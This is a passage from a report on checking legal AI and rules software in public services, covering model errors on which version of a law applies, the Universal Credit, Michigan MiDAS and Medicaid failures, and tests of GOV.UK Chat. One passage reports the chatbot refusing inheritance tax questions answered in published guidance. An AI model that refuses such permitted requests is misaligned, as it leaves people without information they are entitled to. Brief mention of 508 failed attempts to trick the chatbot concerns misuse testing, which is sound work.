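Adding a one-line reminder is an unusually easy way to improve accuracy, but most models were still wrong more often than right. The researchers tested reminders only on cases governed by old law, so the results don't show whether a reminder also makes models apply old law to new events. In the four models measured, reminders increased uncertainty while the models reasoned about versions of the law. That could mean the models were considering alternatives they would otherwise have ignored, although uncertainty alone doesn't prove it.

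The gap remains in newer models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 28% to 32% on old-law cases and 67% to 72% on new-law cases, depending on how much reasoning it did. With a little reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 12% to 41% on old-law cases but fell from 79% to 69% on new-law cases. Some of its improvement may therefore come from applying the Code less often overall, rather than from identifying more accurately which law applies.

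None of these models had retrieval. A date filter would help once the system had the right date, but Huang and colleagues point out that it can't determine which event is decisive or whether an exception applies. Chinese law has transitional rules that depend on such distinctions, including one for contracts signed before the Code took effect and performed afterward.

An agency has an advantage over a general legal assistant because it runs a limited number of schemes, so the policy owner for each one can write down what determines the relevant date. For the heating allowance it is the month of the payment, and for the Child Benefit charge it is the tax year, subject to the rule on backdated claims. The chatbot then asks for that date if it is missing, just as it would ask about a missing energy bill. It should also state the period in its reply, as in "For the tax year 2023 to 2024, you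 have to pay back 80%", so the parent can notice if she meant another year.

### Dates that models remember badly

The system should take the start and end dates of each version from a table, because models recall them unreliably. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LexKairos*, tested eight models on nine tasks about time in Chinese law. The best overall score was 84.57 out of 100, from Gemini 3 Flash with its thinking mode on, but results varied widely between tasks:

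| Task | Best score |
|---|---|
| Count the days between two events in a case | 99% |
| Say whether a given version was in force on a date | 93% |
| Give the date a version took effect | 88% |
| Decide whether a legal right had expired for good | 77% |
| Name the version in force on a date | 61% |

In most failures on the last task, the model named the right statute but gave the wrong version label or none. Under the strict marking, a model that left out "2009 Amendment" could fail even if it could have stated what the law required. That may explain why the models in Huang and colleagues' study were much better at recognising a version when they had only two options.

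The strongest models were nearly perfect at counting days when the case gave the dates. They were weaker at deciding whether a time limit had run out, which also requires the legal rule. That task had only 180 questions, and a companion task on time limits for lawsuits had 109. An appeals chatbot should therefore get the time limit from an official table and use ordinary code for the calculation.

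### From test questions to claimants

The German and French researchers chose questions whose answer depends on the version of the law, and Huang and colleagues used old law for half their cases, so the percentages in these studies don't estimate how often a public chatbot would be wrong. A benefits service might get only one such question in ten. If it answered 35% of those correctly, as Opus 4.5 did from memory, it would get 6.5% of all questions wrong because of them. That share would be higher just after an amendment and in the weeks before a tax deadline.

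A public service also faces a harder task than these tests, because most real questions are less clear about dates and facts. "On March 3, 2017" is easy for a program to find, but a parent is more likely to write "last year" or "when my daughter was born". In January, "last year" could mean the calendar year or the tax year. In the Chinese cases, a court has already established the facts, whereas a claimant may leave out the decisive event or get its date wrong.

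In other respects, a public chatbot's task is easier. Many tax and benefit changes start on a fixed date and alter a few amounts, so the chatbot doesn't have to decide which of several events in a long dispute matters most. Public chatbots also normally retrieve their sources, so the comparison between filtered and unfiltered retrieval is more relevant to them than the results for models answering from memory. None of the studies here followed real claimants or measured what happened to their payments.

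### Recording a change before it takes effect

A new rule usually passes through three stages, and the agency should record the date of each:

- Announced, when the government says what it intends to do.
- Enacted, when the legislature has passed the law.
- In force, when the rule applies to people's cases.

The government announced the new Child Benefit thresholds on 6 March 2024, to apply from 6 April, but had not yet introduced the legislation. If a chatbot had treated the announcement as law, a parent on £58,000 who had stopped her payments might have restarted them in March, believing that the £60,000 threshold already applied, and then owed 80% of the March payments. Cymbler and colleagues call the use of a rule before it is in force "future-law leakage". Their collection of French law includes versions that don't take effect until 2031. A tax rule can also apply from a date before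 the legislature has passed it, so the agency's lawyers need to decide what the chatbot should tell people in the meantime.

The announcement itself can become a source of outdated law. HMRC's policy paper has a section headed "Current law" and says the charge is "currently" tapered between £50,000 and £60,000. Both were accurate in March 2024. A search in 2026 could return that passage without its publication date, and the wording could lead the model to present the old thresholds as current law. Each passage therefore needs its own dates, even when the page it comes from is correct.

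Next, the agency records the transitional provisions in a form that software can use. For the Child Benefit charge, the entry would cover new claims made from 6 April to 7 July 2024 and apply the 2024–25 rules to any backdated payments. It should also state who is excluded, such as a parent who had claimed earlier and only restarted her payments.

Somebody then has to list every answer the change affects. A good start is to search for the old amounts and the amended sections of the Act, in this case sections 681B and 681C of the Income Tax (Earnings and Pensions) Act 2003. The list should include translations, calculators, stored answers, instructions to the model and test questions. Amended rules in decision software need separate checks.

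Worked examples are easy to miss when guidance is updated. HMRC's *PAYE Manual* sets out the old and new rates clearly, but its example for 2024–25 gives 40% of £1,331.20 as £453 instead of £532. £453 is 40% of about £1,133, roughly a year's benefit for one child in 2022–23, so someone may have updated the benefit amount but not the result. A chatbot that retrieved this example could give the wrong charge while citing an official source for the right year.

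### Updating the sources without losing the old law

When the law changes, editors should keep the old version of a page and add the new one beside it, with an end date on the old version and a start date on the new. If an editor overwrites the page, the system can no longer answer questions about earlier years.

*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) recommends distinguishing when a rule has legal effect from when it entered the official record. An agency needs both dates to investigate a complaint. If a parent received a wrong answer on 10 April 2024, the first date shows which rule applied to her, and the second shows whether the system had it yet. A court ruling can change what a provision means without changing its text, so the agency should also record important rulings as changes in the law.

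Finding the version of a law that applied on a given date is easier in some countries than in others. France's official legal database can supply every version of an article with its dates. Germany has no authoritative, machine-readable public database of past versions, so Prior and colleagues used a privately run website. An agency without official versions may be tempted to have a language model merge amendments into the old text. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) cites an earlier test in which the merged text was exactly right for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. A lawyer has to check such a text before the system uses it.

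The developers then rebuild the search index, because the system may otherwise keep retrieving passages from the old copy. They also need to clear saved replies. Many systems reuse replies to common questions, and a reply saved on 5 April would be out of date the next day. Saving the as-of date with each reply stops the system from reusing an outdated one, or from sending a reply about 2024–25 to someone who asked about 2023–24.

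Some developers add a second model to check whether an answer relies on a replaced document. Shah and colleagues found that this check can fail if the list of changes is incomplete. They used 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced, and removed half of the replacements from the list. The table shows how many of those 24 missing replacements each model caught:

| Checking model | Given the two documents only | Given the incomplete list as well |
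|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The models seem to have relied on the list more than on the documents. When warned that the list was incomplete, all but Gemma caught most of the outdated documents they had missed with the list, but false alarms about valid documents also returned. Internet standards are simpler than statutes, where an amendment often changes only one clause. Even so, an agency could reasonably run two separate checks, using ordinary code to look up every cited document in the list and a model to compare the documents without the list.

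### Testing both sides of the date

Before the new rule takes effect, the tester adds questions about it to the regression tests, the fixed set that she runs again after every change. The questions about the old rule stay, with their dates written in. For the Child Benefit charge, the set might include these:

| Situation | Correct charge | Error it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| £58,000 in 2023–24 | 80% | Newer-law bias |
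| £58,000 in 2024–25 | Nothing | Stale law |
| £68,000 in 2024–25 | 40% | Stale law gives 100%, and the new L with the old X gives 80% |
| £85,000 in either year | 100% | The update has damaged an answer that should not change |
| £58,000, new claim on 6 May 2024, backdated to 6 February | Nothing | The system lacks the transitional rule |
| £58,000, existing claimant who restarted payments in March 2024 | 80% of the March payments | The system applies the transitional rule too widely |
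| £58,000, no year given | None until the system has asked for the year | The system guesses the date |

She runs the set with the system's clock at 5 April and again at 6 April. Answers that name a tax year should stay the same, while answers about "this tax year" should change.

She should also reword the questions as a parent might ask them, and include some that compare the two years, such as "Why was I charged last year but not this year?" Cymbler and colleagues warn that a retrieval system may find only one version for a question like this, although their test included no such questions.

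### Blocking the topic when the update is late

HMRC had 31 days between the announcement and the start of the new Child Benefit rule to change its guidance, forms and IT systems, at an estimated cost of £2.7 million. The measure benefited about 485,000 families, of whom around 180,000 were not claiming the benefit or had opted out of payments. A chatbot still using the old threshold could have led some of those 180,000 families not to claim or restart payments.

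If the update isn't ready, the chatbot should stop answering questions on that topic. It can instead show a short approved statement that the rules changed on 6 April, link to the official page and offer to transfer the user to an official. The block also has to cover related questions, because a parent might ask "Is it worth claiming Child Benefit?" without mentioning the charge. The tester can check the block with the same reworded questions.

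The agency can set the block to start automatically on the day the law changes, unless a named official has confirmed that the tests passed. If everyone forgets the amendment, people lose a convenient answer for a few days. The Australian job-seeker software had the opposite default and kept cancelling payments after the law changed. Routine monitoring may catch a change missing from the agency's list, but only after the system has answered some questions under the wrong law.

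## Checking rules written into software

A rules engine doesn't vary its answers as a language model can, but if its rules omit an exception or contain a bad assumption, it makes the same mistake for everyone whose facts match. This has happened in Universal Credit in Britain, unemployment insurance in Michigan, and Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes.

### Two wages in one month

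Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people of working age on low incomes. Software calculates the award for each monthly "assessment period" from the wages that employers report to HMRC. Each period starts on the same day of the month as the person's first claim.

The Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) describes what this did to Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady. She claimed on 31 August 2017, so her periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. Her employer paid her on each month's last working day. In 2018 a claimant with this pattern received one wage on 31 May and the next on Friday 29 June, because 30 June was a Saturday. Both wages fell in the period from 31 May to 29 June, and the next period had none.

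The award for a period is

M − 0.63 × (E − W)

M is the maximum award, E is earnings in the period, and W is the work allowance, the amount a person can earn before the award starts to fall. If E is below W, nothing is deducted. Johnson's maximum award was £953.85, her monthly wage was £472 and her work allowance was £192.

| Wages counted | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
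| One in each period | £777.45 | £777.45 | £1,554.90 |
| Two, then none | £480.09 | £953.85 | £1,433.94 |

The second row is £120.96 lower, which is 63% of £192. Johnson had no earnings in the empty period to set the allowance against, and she could not carry it over. The court counted four empty periods in 2018 for someone with her dates, so the loss came to about £484 over the year. The swings in payment also did harm. Another claimant, Erin Barrett, received over £1,000 for some periods and as little as £55 for others. She fell about £1,800 behind with her rent and used a food bank.

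Johnson, Barrett and two other mothers went to court. In 2019 the Divisional Court held that the department had misread its own regulations. The regulations required a calculation "based on" the amounts received in the period, and the judges thought those words left room for an adjustment when a wage belonged to another month. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that the department had to count whatever arrived in the period, partly because Parliament had intended a computer to do the calculation. On that reading the software applied the regulations correctly, but the court also held that the department had acted irrationally by not adding an exception for people in this position.

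The department had argued that an exception would mean either rebuilding the calculator, which would cost at least £7.35 million, or having officials correct awards by hand, which would take about an hour and a half each. The problem may have affected 85,000 claimants, so one correction for each would have taken 127,500 hours. The court thought a program could recognise two roughly equal wages at the end of a period and move the second into the next period. In 2012, officials had told a minister that they were working on thresholds to flag large changes in earnings, but the final design left the thresholds out.

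The designers also seem to have assumed that employers would follow HMRC's guidance, which tells those who pay early because of a weekend or bank holiday to report the contractual pay date. Some employers reported the actual date, so a tester who used only data that followed the guidance could have missed the problem.

An amendment in force since 16 November 2020 lets the department move a monthly wage to another assessment period, which would give someone in Johnson's position £777.45 twice. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020) puts the share affected at less than 1% of people who work and receive Universal Credit. This is hard to reconcile with the figure of 85,000, which would be about 2.6% of the 3.25 million working households the department expected once the benefit was fully introduced.

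The amendment did not cover earlier periods. In *JN v SSWP (UC)* (2023), a hospital worker had received nothing for four periods under the old regulations. The Upper Tribunal held that the decisions to pay nothing were unlawful anyway, because the Court of Appeal's ruling applied to them. A system that retrieves rules by date would find the old text for those periods, since it was in force then, and would apply it wrongly unless someone had recorded the ruling beside it.

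### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes MiDAS as searching claimants' records for discrepancies, automatically deciding whether they had committed fraud, and collecting money by intercepting their tax refunds and taking part of their wages.

Many discrepancies came from how the program handled pay. Employers reported wages by quarter, but a claimant's benefit depended on what she earned each week. If an employer did not give a weekly breakdown, the program divided the quarter's pay equally among 13 weeks, a method the District Court calls "income-spreading". Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other eight, correctly reporting no wages for them. The program assigns her $500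 in wages for every week of the quarter, so she appears to have hidden $4,000. Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar error with annual income.

The program then sent the claimant a questionnaire. According to a 2023 federal appeals court opinion published by FindLaw, failing to return it or choosing certain multiple-choice answers led to a fraud finding. A claimant who had moved and never saw the questionnaire could therefore be found to have committed fraud.

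Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93%, from a review of some of the cases. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts behind that figure. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (August 2017) presents the state's fuller review.

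| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Early review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final review, decided by the program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final review, referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The final review covers more cases, so 85% is the better figure for decisions that the program made alone. The state conducted both reviews, the early one with the U.S. Department of Labor, and neither was an independent audit. The final review also left out 4,955 cases that appeals had already settled.

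These percentages measure wrong findings of fraud, not wrong amounts. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency reported that in most of the reversed cases, the person had received too much money but had not intended to commit fraud. A mismatch between two records can suggest an overpayment but can't establish what the claimant intended.

Officials involved in the cases did not reliably catch the errors. Partway through the review of cases with some staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of the reversals to averaged quarterly wages. The officials had presumably accepted the program's weekly figures. The U.S. Department of Labor later disallowed the averaging.

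The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). Many more people had their findings reversed. According to the State of Michigan's account of the case (2022), the settlement group was smaller partly because the state's Supreme Court limited it to people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015.

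### Medicaid renewals by household

During the pandemic, states that accepted extra federal money could not remove most people from Medicaid. That condition ended on 31 March 2023, and states began checking everyone's eligibility again. Federal rules require a state to try first to renew each person's coverage using data it already holds, and to send a form only if that fails.

Children usually qualify for Medicaid at higher incomes than their parents. Suppose the limit is 138% of the federal poverty level for a mother and 200% for her son, and the household's income is 160%. The state should renew the son automatically and ask the mother for more information. Some states' software instead tested whether it could renew the whole household. Because it could not renew the mother automatically, it sent a form that covered both of them. If she did not return it, perhaps because she knew her income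 was too high, her son lost his coverage too.

The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) wrote to every state about this error in August 2023. In September it announced that 30 states had reported the problem and that nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, would regain coverage. The renewal rule was not new, but the pause had limited the error's damage for three years.

### Tracing each line of code to the law

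Rules as code is the practice of publishing legal rules as a computer program, ideally written while the law is still in draft. It makes errors easier to find because a checker can link every line of the program to a provision and vice versa.

Tracing each line of code back to a legal provision can reveal rules that the programmers made up. In Michigan, a checker would probably have found no provision that let the agency assign equal pay to every week or treat an unanswered questionnaire as fraud. A checker can also find possible omissions by looking for the code that implements each provision. The Medicaid rule requires a separate test of each person, and a checker would have found no such test in the faulty programs. In Universal Credit, however, a checker would have passed the code because it matched the regulations, at least on the Court of Appeal's reading.

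The checker should use the official text for the relevant date, because even a judgment can quote the wrong version. In *JN v SSWP*, the Upper Tribunal quotes a deduction rate of 65% for assessment periods in 2020. In June 2020, the Court of Appeal gave the rate as 63%. The 65% figure appears to come from an earlier version of the regulation. It made no difference to the appeal, but software using that rate would have underpaid most working claimants.

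Catala, a programming language developed at the French research institute Inria, is designed for this kind of tracing. A programmer and a lawyer work through the law together and write each piece of code beneath the text it implements. Catala code is also structured like a statute, with a general rule followed by exceptions. For the heating allowance, the rule on energy bills would come first, then the exception for boats, then the exception for boats with a mains connection.

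In an ordinary program, programmers often write these conditions as a chain of nested tests, which they may have to rearrange when the law is amended. In Catala, the programmer adds the new exception beside the text of the amendment and names the rule it modifies. If two exceptions apply and neither outranks the other, the program reports a conflict instead of choosing one. When Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko introduced the language in 2021, they used it to code French family benefits and found an error in the official software.

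### Generating tests from the code

Once the rules are in code, a tool can generate test households from them. For the heating allowance, it would work like this:

1. The tool runs the program on an ordinary household, such as a woman of 74 in a flat with an energy bill. It records each condition that the program checked and the result, including "lives on a boat: no".
2. It reverses one of those results, to "lives on a boat: yes", and uses a solver to find a household that fits. A solver is a program that works out whether a set of conditions can all be true together.
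3. It runs the program on the new household. This leads to a condition that the first household never reached, which is whether the boat has a mains connection.
4. It repeats the process until it has tried every path through the code that it can reach.

The tool generates the case of the widow on the canal boat without anyone having to think of it, as long as the code mentions boats. If the programmers left out the exception, the code has no path for it and the tool won't generate that household, so a tester still needs the list of conditions from the statute.

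Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat built CUTECat, a tool of this kind for Catala, and used it to generate hundreds of thousands of tests from laws that included the French housing benefit. The tool supplies the households and the program's answers, but a lawyer has to decide whether those answers are right. An agency couldn't have lawyers check that many, so it would need to choose perhaps one household for each exception and each amount at which the result changes.

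### Comparing related cases

Metamorphic testing reduces the need for known answers. The tester runs two related cases and checks whether the difference between the results makes sense.

Suppose an income tax charges nothing on the first 12,000, 20% on income from 12,000 to 40,000, and 40% on anything above that. An extra 100 of income should therefore raise the tax by no more than 40. The tester runs the program for incomes of 39,950 and 40,050 and gets taxes of 5,590 and 11,220. The tax has risen by 5,630, so the tester knows there is an error without working out the correct tax for either income. The program applies the 40% rate to all income above 12,000 once the total passes 40,000. The correct tax on 40,050 is 5,620.

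Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues used this method on an open-source program for American tax returns. They worked with tax experts to derive the relations from official forms and publications. The errors they found included missing eligibility conditions in updated versions of the program.

The method would also have caught the error in Universal Credit, where a check of code against law would have passed it:

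| Case | Change one fact | What should stay the same | What the software did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Credit | The claim starts on the 31st instead of the 15th | The total award over a year | Reduced it by about £484 |
| Michigan | The employer gives weekly pay instead of a quarterly total | The finding on fraud | Could find fraud only with the quarterly total |
| Medicaid | The mother's income limit is lower | The son's automatic renewal | Stopped renewing him |

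Claire Woods, one of the Universal Credit claimants, could compare her case with that of her sister, whose assessment period ran from the 15th of the month and who did not have the problem.

Metamorphic testing misses an error that affects both cases equally. If the tax program used a tax-free amount of 11,000, everyone earning more than 12,000 would pay 200 too much, but the difference between two neighbouring incomes would still look right. A relation can also be wrong. Universal Credit has a cap on total benefits, and in 2020 the cap did not apply to people who earned at least £604 a month, so someone whose pay rose from £603 to £604 could receive more benefit. A tester who knew nothing about the cap might assume that higher pay should never increase benefit, and would report this as a fault.

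### Checking the reasons in a decision letter

A claimant who loses a benefit normally sees the decision letter but not the code behind the decision. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) tested whether software can check the reason given in the letter against the law. Their system is "neuro-symbolic" because it combines a language model, which reads the text, with a solver, which applies formal logic.

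The researchers used CalFresh, California's version of the SNAP food-aid programme. OpenAI's o1 model translated each provision of the state's manual into a logical rule with a citation, and translated the reason in the county's letter into the same terms. The solver tested whether the rules, the county's reason and the facts of the case could all be true together. If not, it listed a small set of provisions that conflicted with the letter.

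In one case, San Diego County stopped a man's benefits because his income was too high for a household of one. He had $728.11 a month in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, a total of $2,678.41, and the limit was $2,082. The solver found the county's letter consistent with the law. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" and left the reason as it was, the solver reported a conflict and identified the provision on income limits.

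They did the same with 50 cases from California's public register of appeal decisions, so they had 50 consistent letters and 50 contradictory ones. The last column of the table shows how well the system picked out the right provision, measured by F1, the same kind of average of precision and recall as in the CitizenQuery test.

| Subject | Correct verdicts | F1 for the provision |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 100% | 0.83 |
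| Residency | 100% | 0.79 |
| Resources | 100% | 0.72 |
| Student status | 90% | 0.64 |
| Income | 100% | 0.51 |

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla report that 97.7% of verdicts were correct overall. The system usually listed the right provision, but added others. It would get an F1 of 0.5 for naming the right provision and two wrong ones, which still leaves a claimant's lawyer with much less to read.

The contradictory letters were unusually easy to catch, because a letter that approves a claim for having too much income contradicts itself. Real letters are more likely to give a plausible outcome for a bad reason, such as an out-of-date limit or an exception that the county overlooked, and the test did not include such letters.

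A letter may also be consistent with the coded rules but have no support in the law. Suppose a county refuses a woman because she lives on a boat, and no provision mentions boats. If the coded rules list only grounds for refusal, nothing in them contradicts the letter, so the solver would accept it. An agency could add a second check that ignores the letter's reasoning and has the solver test whether the law and the facts allow the opposite outcome. If they do, the law doesn't require the refusal, and an official should review it.

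The results measure the whole system, so they don't show how often o1 translated a provision wrongly. The San Diego example suggests that the translations need checking. Its rule makes anyone with income above the limit ineligible, but according to the appeal decision in the same case, the ordinary limit does not apply to households with an elderly or disabled member. A solver that used the rule as printed would report a conflict if the county correctly approved a 74-year-old whose income was above the limit. The system could score near-perfectly on the 50 cases without exposing an omission like this, because the researchers built the contradictions from grounds cited in the original letters.

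To avoid duplicates, the system also merges legal terms when their similarity score is above 0.85. This might merge "gross income" and "net income", which are close in meaning but can have different limits. An agency that uses a language model to write code should therefore have a lawyer compare every rule with its source, and run the metamorphic and generated tests on the code.

### The next large change in Medicaid

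States will soon have to code a complicated new Medicaid rule. A federal law of July 2025 will require many adults aged 19 to 64 to show 80 hours a month of work, training or community service to keep their coverage. States must start by 1 January 2027 unless the federal government gives them more time. A person can also qualify with a monthly income of at least 80 times the hourly minimum wage, or $580 at the federal rate of $7.25. The law exempts several groups, including parents of children aged 13 or under and people who are medically frail.

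All three of the earlier errors could recur here:

- **Pay dates.** A woman works 50 hours a month at $12 an hour and receives her $600 on the 1st. Because 1 August 2027 is a Sunday, her employer pays her on 30 July. A program that goes by the payment date would count $1,200 for July and nothing for August, and she would fail the test for August.
- **Quarterly wages.** A man earns $1,500 in June and nothing in April or May. He meets the income test for June. If the state has only his quarterly total and divides it by three, he appears to earn $500 a month and fails.
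- **Households.** A mother is exempt because she cares for a disabled relative, but her adult son, who lives with her, is not. A program that tests the household together could ask her for proof of work or wrongly exempt him.

A state can turn each example into a pair of related cases and run both through the program before the rule takes effect. The law also requires states to use data they already hold, where possible, before asking people for proof. This spares people paperwork, but it makes the choice of data more important because many people will never see the figures the program used.

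### Vague standards and disputed readings

Some legal conditions can't be written as a test that a program can run. Afane and colleagues give "good cause" and "reasonable efforts" as examples. They note that early legal expert systems worked well on fixed tests, such as 20 weeks of employment, but failed on standards like these. People also take a long time to develop the judgment these standards require. Afane and colleagues cite a claims processor in California who still referred questions to senior colleagues after 17 years in the job.

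An exact number can hide a vague standard. In the San Diego case, the solver treated the man's income of $2,678.41 as a fact. California's rules required the county to count only income that it could "reasonably anticipate" and to exclude any uncertain part. At his hearing, the man said that his unemployment benefit might end that month. Without it, he would have had $728.11, well below the limit. The judge upheld the county's decision, but the outcome depended on how certain the benefit was, which the solver could not assess. The software should prompt an official to decide whether such a condition is met and record her reasons, then use her answer in the rest of the calculation.

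Formal checks also can't show that the programmers read the law correctly. If a lawyer and a programmer share a misunderstanding, the code will match their notes and pass every test in their test set. In the Universal Credit case, two courts read the words "based on" in opposite ways. A program that followed the Divisional Court's 2019 reading would have been wrong under the Court of Appeal's reading in June 2020, although neither the words nor the code had changed.

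An agency can record each disputed reading of the law beside the code that depends on it, with the name of the lawyer who approved it. If a court later rejects that reading, the programmers can find every affected line and the agency can search for the decisions that relied on it.

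## Setting the limits of a public chatbot and judging it ready to open

People can ask a public chatbot anything, whereas a rules engine answers only the questions its programmers have coded. Before launching a chatbot, the agency therefore has to decide which questions the chatbot may answer and how many wrong answers are acceptable. GOV.UK Chat, which the British government opened to users of its GOV.UK app in 2026, is an unusually well-documented example.

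### How GOV.UK Chat handles a question

The system's official record, *GOV.UK Chat*, describes the version that the government piloted in October 2025. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) adds detail from the team that built it. Suppose a parent asks whether a pay rise will affect her childcare support. Her question passes through these stages:

1. The software looks for patterns such as email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers. If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells her why.
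2. A language model classifies the question, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or a genuine question about guidance, and picks a type of response from a fixed set. A guardrail blocks inappropriate questions, and the chatbot can ask her to clarify an ambiguous one.
3. The search finds passages close in meaning to the question and moves current, relevant types of page up the ranking. It covers about 100,000 of GOV.UK's 700,000 or more pages, because a filter removes documents that may contain personal data or don't suit a chatbot.
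4. The model writes an answer from those passages, with instructions to ignore what it learned in training. If they cover only part of the question, it gives a partial answer.
5. A second guardrail, also a language model, checks the answer's tone and quality and whether it amounts to advice. It can block the answer.
6. The parent sees the answer with links to the pages behind it and a reminder to check them.

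No official reads the answer before the user does. The only human review the record describes is that users can check the linked pages. The record lists no appeal route, on the grounds that the tool makes no decisions.

The guardrails have worked well against deliberate misuse. The Government Digital Service counted 508 attempts during the pilots to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate or harmful reply, and reports that all of them failed. A polite, well-written answer that gets the law wrong is harder for guardrails to catch.

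### What the 90% figure measures

In the first of the two pilots, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions through the app over four weeks. The Government Digital Service reports that accuracy rose from 76% at its earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics.

The team graded only some of the answers. It manually scored 1,084 question-answer pairs from the web pilot and reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions from the app. If the 90% comes from the app questions, its margin of error is less than two percentage points.

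Subject experts and automated tools judged the answers, but the published results don't separate the experts' judgments from the tools'. An answer counted as accurate only if it met every standard that applies to published GOV.UK content. Many of the "inaccurate" answers covered only part of the question. The definition is strict, but it gives a trivial omission the same weight as a mistake that makes someone lose a benefit.

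After the team added clarifying questions, the chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy rate applies only to the answers it gave, out of 100 such questions it answered about 79 accurately and 9 inaccurately, and left 12 unanswered.

The chatbot went live quietly on 26 March 2026. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that people had asked it more than 15,000 questions by the official launch in mid-May, and that it performed at the same level as in the recent pilot. If the pilot's rates held and every question was within scope, about 1,300 answers would have been inaccurate. Tax was among the most common topics, but the government has not published a separate accuracy figure for it.

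### The tests at launch

Outside testers soon found errors in the chatbot's answers on tax. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reports tests that Dan Neidle, founder of the research group Tax Policy Associates, ran for The Times. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group published its own tests in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), and the consumer organisation Which? tested the chatbot with questions its readers often ask.

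| Tester | Question | Answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neidle | Will a £1,000 rise from £99,000 affect tax-free childcare? | No, the scheme has no upper income limit | The limit is £100,000 |
| Neidle | Is there tax to pay on two MacBooks sold for £1,300? | It depends on whether capital gains tax applies to the profit | That tax does not apply to a MacBook |
| LITRG | Is capital gains tax due on a house given to a sister? | No | The law generally treats the gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due |
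| LITRG | My pension is £33,000. Must I give back my heating payment? | No, followed by advice to check | Total income counts, and the threshold is £35,000 |
| Which? | How is rental income taxed? | The basic rules, correctly | It left out the choice between a £1,000 allowance and actual expenses |
| LITRG | Does £5,000 of bank interest require a tax return? | Not by itself, but other factors may | None |

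The chatbot's childcare answer may have been right, but the reason it gave was false. According to HMRC, each parent may earn "no more than £100,000". The rise in Neidle's question takes his pay to exactly £100,000, so he might have stayed eligible. But a parent who relied on the chatbot's reason when accepting a slightly larger rise could lose up to £2,000 a year for each child. A grader who checked only the "yes" or "no" might have passed this answer.

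The testers picked their own questions, so their results don't give an error rate. LITRG thought accuracy on tax looked lower than 90%, but acknowledged that its sample was much smaller than the government's.

In one of the worst answers, the chatbot said there was no income limit, and in another it said there was no tax charge. The search may have missed the relevant passage, and the model may have treated the lack of any mention in the other passages as proof. An agency could add a guardrail that blocks any answer claiming there is no limit, deadline or tax unless this is stated explicitly in a retrieved passage.

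The tests also raise doubts about the chatbot's limits. It refused to tell Which? how to reduce inheritance tax, even after the reporter rephrased the question and even though GOV.UK publishes the rules. Yet it gave a definite and wrong "no" about the house. The refusals seem to depend much less on how much harm a wrong answer could do than on whether a question sounds like a request for advice.

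The government replied that the chatbot provides information about its services, not guidance. Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, said the team had tested it "to essentially destruction" and called it "much more accurate than the human context". LBC quotes no response from him on the individual answers. As of early October 2026, the government does not appear to have published a correction to either of Neidle's examples, and no outside body appears to have published a test on a large random sample of questions.

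The Government Digital Service says it cannot make one-off fixes for particular questions, because the chatbot covers so many pages and every improvement has to work across all of them. That is reasonable for the wording of answers, but it shouldn't stop the service from blocking a topic or referring users to a calculator.

### Canada's chatbots and call centres

The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) has had two kinds of chatbot, which press reports often confuse. Charlie, introduced in 2020, was a rule-based program (CFJC Today, *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI*, 2025). In March 2025 the agency added a test version of a generative AI chatbot. It covered charities, personal income tax and access to CRA accounts (The Hill Times, *From chatbots to translation*). The agency then told Parliament that the chatbot's sources would grow from 6,000 web pages to over 18,000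 by early November (Canada Revenue Agency, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)*, 2025).

The 90% target comes from internal documents that Blacklock's Reporter obtained. A target doesn't show how often the chatbot is wrong, although Western Standard, which relays the story, concludes that it is wrong 10% of the time. A National Post report reproduced by the AI Incident Database gives a figure of about 90% for a version the agency had not yet released. Neither report describes an independent test.

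The Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) included an independent test of the agency's chatbot, Charlie. Charlie answered two of six tax questions accurately, while other public AI tools answered five. Because the test had only six questions, Charlie's true accuracy could be anywhere from 4% to 78%, and that of the other tools from 36% to almost 100%.

The audit provides much better evidence about the agency's staff. Between February and May 2025, auditors made 167 calls and asked general questions about tax and benefits. They also assessed 153 recordings of real calls, 51 on each subject. Some of these callers asked general questions, and others asked about their own accounts.

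| Subject | Auditors' calls: accurate | Auditors' calls: complete | Recorded general questions: accurate | Recorded account questions: accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% | 50% | 93% |
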